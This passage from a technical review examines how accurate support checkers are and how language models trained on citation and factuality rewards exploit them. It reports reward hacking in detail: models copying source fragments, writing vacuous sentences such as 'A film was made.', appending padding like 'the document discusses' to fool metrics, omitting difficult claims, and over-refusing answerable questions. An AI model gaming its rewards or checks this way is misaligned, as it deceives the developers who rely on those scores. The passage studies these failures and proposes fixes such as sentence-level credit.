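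The citation reward makes up a fifth of the total reward. Half of the total comes from a judge that compares the report with a list of criteria, and the rest depends on the output format and the number of searches. Whether the report's citations support its claims can change the total by at most 0.12 out of 1. That difference can still decide which answers GRPO reinforces once every answer in a group has earned the easy format and search points. A developer who wants to penalize wrong figures more heavily can score partial support as zero, which would lower B's F1 from 0.67 to 0 and the answer's average from 67% to 50%.

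## How accurate support checkers are

Citation recall, FActScore and the training rewards based on them all depend on a support checker's verdicts. Researchers test checkers by comparing those verdicts with human labels, usually on text that wasn't optimized to pass the checker, so the error rates they measure may change once text is optimized that way.

LLM-AggreFact, a common test, combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. The claims come from news summaries, answers to questions, Wikipedia articles and similar texts. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 25% of unsupported ones would score 85%.

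In November 2026 the highest published average on the leaderboard was 79.5%, from nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report the same figure for a three-model system that their company sells. Progress has been slow, since Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, already gave 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck.

### How many unsupported claims get through

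Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to false passes and false rejections, so two checkers can score about the same while making different mixes of the two errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra accepted 28.

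Based on the published counts, Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, about 27% compared with 18% for Jev. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, while Jev cost about five cents.

| Checker | Tested by | False pass rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Godbole and Jia | 34% | 12% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | Godbole and Jia | 31% | 16% |
| Unnamed commercial decision model | Hobbs and Hinson | 33% | 11% |
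| GauntletScore | Hobbs and Hinson | 23% | 18% |
| Jev | Do Rosario and Atef | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Do Rosario and Atef | 14% | 27% |

The three studies can be compared only roughly, because the first four rows average the rates over datasets and the last two pool all the claims. Pooling would lower the unnamed model's false pass rate from 33% to about 26%, because the model does relatively well on the datasets with the most unsupported claims. Researchers Do Rosario and Atef also work for an AI company, though both teams released their predictions so others can check the scores.

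Accuracy also varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The unnamed model's false pass rate was 16% on one set of chatbot answers and 63% on a set of news summaries. In the news set, each claim is a whole summary of several sentences, often with one wrong detail. GauntletScore, which checks such summaries a sentence at a time, caught 33 of the 57 bad ones, while the unnamed model caught 21. Splitting therefore seems to help when the unit is longer than a sentence, even though it did little for single sentences in MiniCheck's tests. The drawback is that GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the unnamed model. The claims it wrongly rejected were often fair paraphrases or had a trivial detail missing from the source.

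### The best checker depends on the dataset

Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scorers on generated answers, against human labels of whether the cited evidence supported each sentence. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as an LLM judge on smaller samples, but got no usable score for 15% of those items. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | General entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
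|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search answers) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (expert questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short quotes) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | not tested |

The general entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. BERTScore did poorly on AttributedQA and well on LFQA. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using a language model's representation of each word in context. It measures similarity and cannot test whether the source supports the claim.

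An AUROC of 0.91 means that a randomly chosen supported sentence in LFQA resembled its source more closely than a randomly chosen unsupported one about 91% of the time. This difference may reflect how those answers were written rather than whether their sources supported them. An optimizer could erase it by writing unsupported sentences in the source's own words.

The entailment model's failure on LFQA is harder to explain. LFQA's evidence averages 321 words, three times as long as AttributedQA's, and a model trained on pairs of short texts may be poor at combining facts from many sentences. The model did well on HAGRID, where answers are long but evidence is short, which fits this explanation. However, doubling the amount of text the model could process did not help on LFQA. Even for evidence of similar length, its AUROC was 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. A second entailment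 model, trained on fact-checking data, reached 0.72 on LFQA, so part of the problem was specific to the first model.

A developer without labels for a new dataset might choose the scorer with the best average on other datasets. Ding and colleagues tested this rule by choosing a scorer on three datasets and applying it to a fourth. The loss is the difference in AUROC between the chosen scorer and the best automatic scorer on the fourth dataset.

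| New dataset | Scorer with the best average on the other three | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.21 |
| LFQA | General entailment model | 0.38 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.06 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.04 |

The average loss was 0.172. Using MiniCheck every time would have lost only 0.044, though nobody could have known that before seeing all four results. Results on eight more datasets from LLM-AggreFact strengthen the case for MiniCheck, which was the best scorer on four and lost 0.015 on average across all eight. It is a sensible default for a builder with no labels, but a small labeled sample of the grader's own text would be a better guide than these averages.

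### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Two checkers with similar accuracy can flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, whose balanced accuracies were within about a point of each other. For each dataset, they divided the number of claims that both checkers flagged as unsupported by the number that at least one flagged. The result was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. A developer who reads only the flagged claims would therefore see different problems depending on the checker.

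Checkers also misjudge how many errors a system makes. If u is the true share of unsupported claims, p the false pass rate and r the false rejection rate, the checker will flag this share of all claims:

flagged = u(1 − p) + (1 − u)r

If a checker misses 25% of unsupported claims (p) and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones (r), it flags 19% of all claims when 20% are unsupported, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. When 50% are unsupported, it flags only 40%, and when 5% are unsupported, it flags 8.5%. The checker can therefore make a bad system look better than it is and a good system look worse, so an improvement from 50% to 5% would look like one from 40% to 8.5%.

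Godbole and Jia found much larger errors in summaries of media interviews. The table covers the system for which GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was furthest off.

| Source of the estimate | Unsupported sentences | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 19% | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6% | 19% |
| A smaller version of MiniCheck | 31% | 79% |

GPT-4 Turbo and the small MiniCheck model both had a balanced accuracy of just under 69% on this dataset. GPT-4 Turbo let most unsupported sentences through, and MiniCheck rejected many supported ones. The errors grow when a grader scores whole summaries, because one wrong verdict on a sentence can change the verdict on the summary.

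The checkers' rankings of systems were somewhat more reliable. On datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs on average and the larger MiniCheck misjudged 20%. Every mistake was either finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing one that the labels did show. Neither checker ever preferred a system that people had found significantly worse.

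### Wording that matches the source

Godbole and Jia also measured how a claim's wording affects a checker's verdict. They used ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the source. Suppose Harding's study contains the sentence "The new lamps cut the town's street lighting bill by 35%."

| Claim | Two-word sequences found in the source | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
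| The new lamps cut the town's street lighting bill by 60%. | 9 of 10 | no |
| Wexcombe now pays 35% less to light its streets. | 0 of 8 | yes |

A checker that relied on shared wording would get both claims wrong, and the five checkers in the study tended to make both kinds of mistake. They missed more unsupported claims when the wording closely matched the source, catching only about half of those with the highest overlap in summaries and long answers. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different words.

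This pattern alone does not prove that shared wording caused the verdicts. An unsupported claim with high overlap often has a single wrong detail, which any reader could miss, and a heavy paraphrase may require inference to verify. Better evidence comes from Ramprasad and Wallace (cited by Godbole and Jia), who found that editing a claim without changing its meaning could raise its score. Since the meaning stayed the same, the wording must have affected the score.

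A provenance check is therefore partly a surface-feature check. It uses the source, but its result depends to some extent on how closely the claim's wording matches the source's, and an optimizer can change the claim's wording without changing the facts. The obvious way is to copy from the source, which models do learn to do in training.

Cutting a long source into chunks makes the checker more dependent on wording in one respect. When Godbole and Jia gave the larger MiniCheck model 500-token chunks instead of whole documents, its false rejection rate rose from 16% to 20.5%, and from 16% to 36% on the Wikipedia claims. Verdicts changed to "unsupported" most often when a claim's wording came from more than one chunk. The false pass rate fell slightly, from 31% to 28%. In these documents, missing evidence was a bigger problem than the extra chances for a claim to pass by mistake.

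### Judging citations in a long report

LLM-AggreFact gives the checker a claim and a document. Leung and colleagues tested judges on long reports with links to web pages, which is closer to a citation grader's job. They generated overviews of 25 topics and put errors into about 60% of the claims. Eight LLM judges then graded 624 claim-citation pairs for relevance and support.

One altered claim describes the Taylor series, a way of approximating a function around a chosen point, as a sum of finitely many terms. It cites an online calculus textbook. The book covers Taylor series, so it is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it does not support the claim. The citation should pass for relevance and fail for support, as should the citation of Harding's study for sentence B.

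With passing pairs as the positive class, the eight models' F1 scores ranged from 0.700 to 0.908 on relevance and from 0.649 to 0.750 on support. GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support, but the differences on support were small enough that they could be due to chance. Price did not reliably predict quality, since GPT-5-mini was the third-cheapest model.

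The relevance scores partly reflect an unclear prompt. Judges had to decide both whether the page was on the same topic and whether it provided "supporting information" for the claim. A judge could reasonably fail the calculus textbook on that wording. All eight judges passed too few pairs on relevance, between 43% and 72% instead of the correct 79%. Getting separate scores for topic and support requires a topic prompt that doesn't mention support.

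The test deliberately includes few supported pairs (18.4%), which lowers F1 scores on support. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67, but with the same error rates it would score about 0.84 if half of the pairs were supported.

The false pass rate is more useful than F1 for a grader used in optimization. Leung and colleagues plot these rates without listing them, but their other numbers imply a range of about 2% to 14% on support. For example, GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 94 of the 115 supported pairs, and its F1 implies that it also accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported ones, or 14%. Because supported pairs were rare, those 71 made up 43% of the pairs it accepted.

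False rejections were more common, ranging from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. In training, the strictest judges would rarely reward a bad citation, but they would also withhold credit from many good ones. A model could learn to cite less, or to make only claims that the source states almost word for word.

The false pass rates are lower than most of those on LLM-AggreFact, possibly because the test uses only one document and its errors were planted, which may make them easier to spot than natural ones. The judges rejected nearly all claims that the researchers had negated, but only about 86% of those with the subtlest edits. Another possible reason is that the labels began as the verdicts of six LLM judges, two of which were among the eight tested. A person reviewed every label, but a reviewer who sees a unanimous verdict may be inclined to accept it.

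### When a judge already knows the answer

A judge could reject the false claim about Taylor series without reading the textbook, because any recent model has learned in training that the series is usually infinite. Tests built from well-known facts therefore measure both recall and the ability to check a claim against a source. A provenance check should depend only on the source, which can conflict with what the judge learned in training.

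Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts deliberately by replacing the reference answers to questions with wrong ones. Thirteen LLM judges were then asked to grade responses against whichever reference they received. For example, if the reference named the wrong goalkeeper, a judge should pass a response that gave that name and fail one that gave the real goalkeeper's name.

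On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of responses correctly with the original references and 49.8% after the researchers replaced those references with random answers of the same type. When the replacements were wrong but plausible, it graded 77.1% correctly. The judge models' most common mistake was rejecting a response that matched the reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared in a control where the new reference agreed with the judge's prior knowledge, so the judges could do the task but were relying on that knowledge instead of the reference.

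Newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. Qwen3-30B lost 49 points on SciQ, but a version that reasons before answering lost only 14. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family.

Prompting helped less. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points when the wrong answers were random, though it reduced the loss when they were plausible.

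These were short answers, and a cited page gives a judge more information than a single name, so the effect may differ in size for support checking. *Task Matters* (2026) found that conflicts between a supplied text and a model's memory also bias evaluation by open models. For a citation grader, the risk is greatest when a source reports something surprising. A judge might reject an accurate summary of a study that overturned an accepted result, or accept a well-known fact that the cited page never mentions.

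A builder can test whether a judge is grading from memory instead of from the cited source by giving it a few claims that are true but unsupported by their source, or false but supported. For example, a judge fails the test if it accepts a beekeeping page as support for the claim that a Taylor series is an infinite sum.

### Errors in the human labels

All these error rates treat the human label as correct, but people make mistakes too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 entries in a search competition. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label 56% of the time when the assessors labeled from scratch, and 72% when they edited the model's labels. The higher figure may partly reflect people's reluctance to change an existing label.

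Most disagreements involved partial support. A second person who reassessed them agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Some assessors had not read the passages carefully. A checker's measured false pass rate can therefore include supported claims that a person mislabeled as unsupported.

Labels may also explain why every checker does badly on ExpertQA, where the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact score only about 60%. Ding and colleagues call ExpertQA underspecified. In some datasets, the human labelers may also have seen information that the checker did not, which Godbole and Jia note as a limitation of their own results.

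Recent judges can agree closely with people on clearer cases. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims the annotator called unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. But the sample is small, and a checker that passes 2% of unsupported claims would still catch all 46 about 39% of the time. The researchers also balanced the sample using Gemini's own verdicts, which may have favored clear cases. On a different set of claims, another annotator accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 flagged as unsupported. The researchers attributed this to the model's stricter standard for overstatement.

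The results suggest that a good current judge makes few mistakes on clear cases and that much of the remaining error is in borderline ones. This is less reassuring when text is optimized against the judge, because the optimizer can learn to write borderline claims.

### What selection does to a false pass rate

Even when a checker's false pass rate is low, redrafting an unsupported claim raises the chance that some version will pass. If a checker wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims and its mistakes are independent across versions, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight versions of such a claim is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. The same calculation gives 70% at GPT-6 Astra's false pass rate and 88% at Jev's.

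A checker's verdicts on the eight versions are seldom independent. All eight make roughly the same claim about the same source, so a rejection of one version usually helps predict the verdict on the next. Each of the three checkers in the table accepts 10% of unsupported claims when it checks one version of each claim.

| How the mistakes are spread | Chance that at least one of eight versions passes |
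|---|---|
| Every version of every claim has a 10% chance of passing | 57% |
| A fifth of claims have a 50% chance per version, and the rest never pass | 20% |
| A tenth of claims pass in every version, and the rest never pass | 10% |

An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish these checkers, because it tests each claim only once. To find out which one a grader resembles, a builder can write several versions of each bad claim and count how many claims have at least one version that passes. The last checker in the table resists rewording best, but a model in training could learn which tenth of the bad claims always pass and make more of them.

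A second checker helps less than its error rate suggests. If two checkers each passed 10% of bad claims and made independent mistakes, only 1% of bad claims would pass both, and the chance that at least one of eight independent versions of a bad claim would pass both is about 8%. In practice, checkers share many mistakes. Counts from do Rosario and Atef imply that Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. People may have mislabeled some of those 66 claims.

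Other comparisons had similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and LLMs tend to be wrong on the same cases when they grade answers against a list of criteria. Using a decision model first and sending uncertain cases to the best LLM judge changed accuracy by −2.1 to +1.3 points compared with using that judge alone. Hobbs and Hinson's combination of three models scored 80.0% on a sample where the strictest of the three scored 79.6% alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

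Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. When Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 items, the models' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47.

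## How trained models exploit support scores

A model in training can raise its support score even if the checker never makes a mistake. It can copy sentences from the source, write sentences too obvious to be wrong, or leave out every difficult claim, and the checker will correctly find nothing to reject. These exploits work because most support scores measure the share of sentences that pass, not how much a reader learns from them.

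### Why copying pays

To measure how much a model gains by copying, Pham and colleagues sorted sentences into *copied* and *authored* ones. A word counts as copied if it lies in a run of at least five words that also appears in the retrieved passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words are copied, and as authored otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts. The reward is the share of all sentences that it accepts:

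R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n

Writing ρ for the copied share n_c/n, so that n_a/n is 1 − ρ, gives

R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the model can raise its reward by copying more sentences instead of writing them. Suppose the checker accepts 80% of authored sentences (s_a = 0.80) and 95% of copied ones (s_c = 0.95). If the model copies 40% of its sentences, the reward is 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. If it copies 90%, the reward rises to 0.935, even though the checker still rejects one in five of the sentences the model writes itself.

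The gap between s_c and s_a is real. In samples from four untrained models on four sets of questions, the reward's checker always rejected authored sentences more often than copied ones. People who labeled a separate set of 131,087 sentences found errors in 12.2% of the authored ones and 1.9% of the copied ones, so copied sentences would still score higher with a better checker.

Selecting answers by reward can exploit the gap without any training. When Pham and colleagues drew eight answers from an untrained model and kept the one with the highest reward, the copy share rose for every model and every set of questions.

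The five-word rule doesn't create this preference either. Among authored sentences, the checker accepted 75% of the third that least resembled a sentence in the passages and 91% of the third that most resembled one. The difference may come partly from the checker's reliance on shared wording and partly from close paraphrases being more accurate.

### What happened in training

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to raise this reward. The table gives results on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. All columns except length are percentages. *Exact match* is the share of short reference answers that appear in the model's answer. The *vacuous share* is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker also accepts when given only the question.

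| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous share | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO reached a reward of 98.9, close to the maximum, by copying short fragments. By the end of training, 81% of its answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. The model must also have become more selective about what it copied. Before training, the checker accepted about 96% of its copied sentences on ASQA, so copying everything at that rate would have given a reward of only about 96. Shortening answers from 74 words to 14 probably lowered exact match more than copying did,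 since the DPO model copied more than the untrained one and lost only four points.

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original behavior. It held the copy share steady, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more than twice as often. The effects differed on other models. Across five sets of questions, a smaller Qwen model refused 44% of the time on average, while two Llama models copied more than before training.

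The copy penalty subtracts λ times the answer's copy share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to the measured gap between s_c and s_a, which is just enough to cancel the benefit of copying in the formula. Copying fell, but the model declined 64.5% of the questions, typically stating that the passages did not contain the answer. The checker must have accepted most of these refusals, because the reward would otherwise have been far below 92.0. Across all models and question sets, 47% of this method's refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least partly.

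Llama 3.1 8B learned another way to score well under plain GRPO. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8%, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. The copy share dropped from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer watching only that measure would have considered the training a great success.

### Giving credit to sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy, *Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), changes both what earns a reward and what GRPO compares. Each sentence has to pass three tests:

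1. **Copying.** The sentence earns nothing if at least half of its words are copied.
2. **Vacuity.** The sentence earns nothing if the checker also accepts it from the question alone.
3. **Support.** The checker estimates the probability p that the passages support the sentence, and the sentence earns max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5).

The last formula gives no credit at p = 0.5 or below, 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and full credit at p = 1. A sentence that barely passes therefore gets much less credit than one with p near 1.

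ASC then standardizes each sentence's credit against all the sentences in the group of answers, where ordinary GRPO standardizes whole answers. Suppose a group has two answers. The first has two grounded sentences (authored, not vacuous and supported) and one copied sentence. The second has two grounded sentences and one unsupported one. If the checker is certain about every supported sentence, the advantages are:

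| Sentences | Credit under ASC | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, two grounded | 1 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 1, one copied | 0 | +1 | −1.41 |
| Answer 2, two grounded | 1 | −1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 2, one unsupported | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's grounded sentences less likely. It also encourages the model to leave things out, since deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward from 2/3 to 1. In real samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, 76% of the grounded ones and 59% of the vacuous ones. Under ASC, a sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever another sentence earns credit.

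### How well ASC worked

Pham and colleagues trained four models with ASC and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Their main judge was Gemma-4-31B, which is from a different family than the training checker. According to Gemma's verdicts, the share of authored sentences without support fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, with a median reduction of 38%. Scoring with a smaller version of MiniCheck, also not used in training, showed a median increase of 46% in supported authored sentences per answer. This version may share some mistakes with the training checker, which is a larger MiniCheck, but the number of supported authored sentences also rose in every combination when Gemma was the judge.

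The error rates depend heavily on the judge. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as an error only when Gemma rejects it with near certainty, a rule they chose because it matched human labels well. By this rule, Gemma rejects 5% of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences on ASQA, while the smaller MiniCheck rejects 18%. The comparison between models is more informative than either figure.

Human annotators labeled one authored sentence from each model's answer to each of 250 questions, without knowing which model had written it. They judged 33.2% of the untrained Llama 3.1 8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC version's. That is a reduction of about a quarter, smaller than the 38% measured with Gemma in the same setting.

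The next table compares whole answers, averaged over the 20 combinations. "Sentence reward" is a version that compares sentences but doesn't test for copying or vacuity. The win rate is how often Gemma picked a trained model's answer over the untrained model's, with ties counted as half. Coverage, measured only on the question sets with reference answers, is the share of a reference answer's key points that the model's answer contains.

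| Training | Reward | Win rate against no training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | | 45.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7% | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 90.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| Sentence reward | 92.2% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| ASC | 90.6% | 51.0% | 46.8% |

A developer who chose among these methods by reward would pick GRPO with a KL penalty, even though its answers were worse than the untrained model's. Gemma rated ASC's answers about as good as the untrained model's, and a second LLM judge gave a similar result. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, with ties in the rest. ASC seems to make answers more reliable without making them worse, which none of the other methods did consistently.

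When trained without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Without the vacuity test, its error rate on a held-out set of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

ASC has several limits:

- **Paraphrase.** Changing a few words can turn a copied sentence into an authored one. In one example, a passage describes Linux as "very much like UNIX" and the ASC model writes "very similar to UNIX". Near-copies did become rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations, so the models were not relying on this trick, but longer training might teach them to.
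- **Too few refusals.** The reward favors supported sentences over a refusal, so ASC models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. Gemma usually preferred the refusals.
- **Relevance.** No test asks whether a sentence helps to answer the question. A supported fact about something else earns full credit, and so does a grounded sentence that repeats an earlier one.
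- **Evidence.** The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and Pham and colleagues trained each comparison method only once per model.

Some users want copied text. A quotation helps a lawyer looking for the wording of a contract more than a paraphrase does, and Pham and colleagues recommend the ordinary reward for that purpose.

### Padding that fools the checker

The vacuous sentences in Llama's answers were about the question, but Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested text with no factual content. They collected the summaries that six automatic metrics scored highest and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them, which produced the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a full sentence claiming that the summary agreed with the document.

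These phrases, used alone in place of a summary, scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four of the metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), which run from 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors.

Individual scores could move much further than the averages. MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory" and 0.49 to the same claim followed by "The document discusses." At a threshold of 0.5, the padded claim would still just fail. AlignScore's score for a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would pass. Ramprasad and Wallace picked these examples because the changes were large, so the averages are a better guide to what a typical padded summary gains.

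Scoring each sentence separately would stop padding from raising the score of the claim next to it, but the padding could then pass as a sentence of its own. MiniCheck gave "The document discusses" a score of 0.98 in one example. Two of the four sentences in the Wexcombe answer have support, so an optimizer could raise the supported share from 50% to 75% by adding four sentences like that one. ASC's vacuity test would probably catch them, since a sentence that passes against almost any document should also pass against the question.

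GPT-4o-mini, the only prompted language model among the six metrics, was the least affected by the padding. It was also better than the others at telling real corrections from harmless rewording, although it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. The test did not include training against GPT-4o-mini, so it shows only that phrases that fool small checkers do not fool it. An optimizer might find other phrases that fool it.

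### Padding with true statements

True but uninformative claims can also inflate a text's score. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to write biographies that were either trivial ("Adil Rami is a professional football player") or repetitive. Both kinds scored far higher than ordinary biographies on FActScore, the share of atomic facts that a trusted source supports.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
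|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and knows far less than Mistral, yet its trivial biographies easily beat Mistral's ordinary ones.

Core is a filter that runs after the software has split a text into claims and before it checks them. It first gives each claim c a weight:

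w(c) = −log P(c | facts true of everyone in the category)

For biographies, the general facts include "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A small model estimates each claim's probability. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. Core then drops claims that follow from the general facts and selects a set of claims in which none entails another, choosing the set with the highest total weight. Only the selected claims count toward the score.

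Without Core, the Wexcombe answer scored 5/9, or 56%, partly because "the new lamps brought changes to the town" counted as a supported fact. Adding five paraphrases of that fact would raise the score to 10/14, or 71%. Core should drop all six versions. It should also drop "the new lamps cut the lighting bill", which follows from the claim that they cut it by 60%, and "night-time accidents fell", which follows from the claim that they fell by a third. That would leave three supported claims out of six, or 50%, however many paraphrases were added.

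Jiang and colleagues tested Core on text made to exploit FActScore, but not on text from a model trained to exploit Core. The filter relies on two small entailment models, and training against it could favor trivial claims that those models score as surprising.

### Leaving out difficult claims

Writing one correct fact is much easier than writing fifty without a mistake, so rewarding *precision* alone (the share of claims that are supported) encourages shorter answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports models that avoided errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Adding a reward for the number of claims lengthened the answers but also gave the lowest accuracy of the approaches tested on three benchmarks.

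Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that precision rewards shorten answers, but their main comparison shows a different problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a precision score of F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims, with or without extra terms for detail and relevance. For the relevance term, a language model compared each answer with one from a reference model. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's to determine the final win rates.

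| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With precision alone, the answers contained more supported claims than before. The extra 1 in the denominator is a likely reason. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 1/2, while an answer with twenty correct claims scores 20/21, so the formula discourages very short answers.

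The model's answers drifted off the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail made the drift worse while improving both factual measures. Adding the relevance term fixed the drift and lowered precision by less than two points, according to GPT-4o. No human judged the answers.

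Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced this method and four others, and found off-topic claims in about two fifths of the long answers. Filtering out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general requests. However, the untrained model lost about as much as the trained ones. The reproduction therefore shows that irrelevant facts raise the scores, but not that training made the models write more of them. It used a tenth of the original training steps for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, which may have been too few to cause the drift.

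FAITH, one of the five methods, produced extreme omission. Its training examples were short questions with short answers, and the trained model answered requests for biographies with a word or a brief sentence. Amatya and colleagues counted 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. The FAITH model still had the highest average precision of all the models, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained one.

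They exposed the problem by adding a recall score:

recall = min(1, F/K)

K is the number of claims a good answer should contain. For biographies, it was set to 20, based on the median number of claims in an earlier set of answers. FAITH's recall was 0.019, compared with 0.472 for the untrained model. An answer padded with off-topic facts would score well on this formula, so the formula works best after a relevance filter.

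Precision can also depend heavily on how empty answers are scored. On the more general requests, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claim. Its precision was 10.1% when those answers counted as zero and 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

A shorter answer can still be an improvement. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicted the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. The trained models made far fewer false claims in long answers but kept nearly the same number of correct ones. Counting correct claims, not just words, distinguishes this result from FAITH's one-word biographies.

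### Refusing to answer

The reward in *Train for Truth* gives full marks to "I don't know", because a refusal contradicts nothing. The reward also accepts a claim that the documents never mention, such as the one about road accidents in Wexcombe. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on a KL penalty to keep the model answering, and stopped training if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

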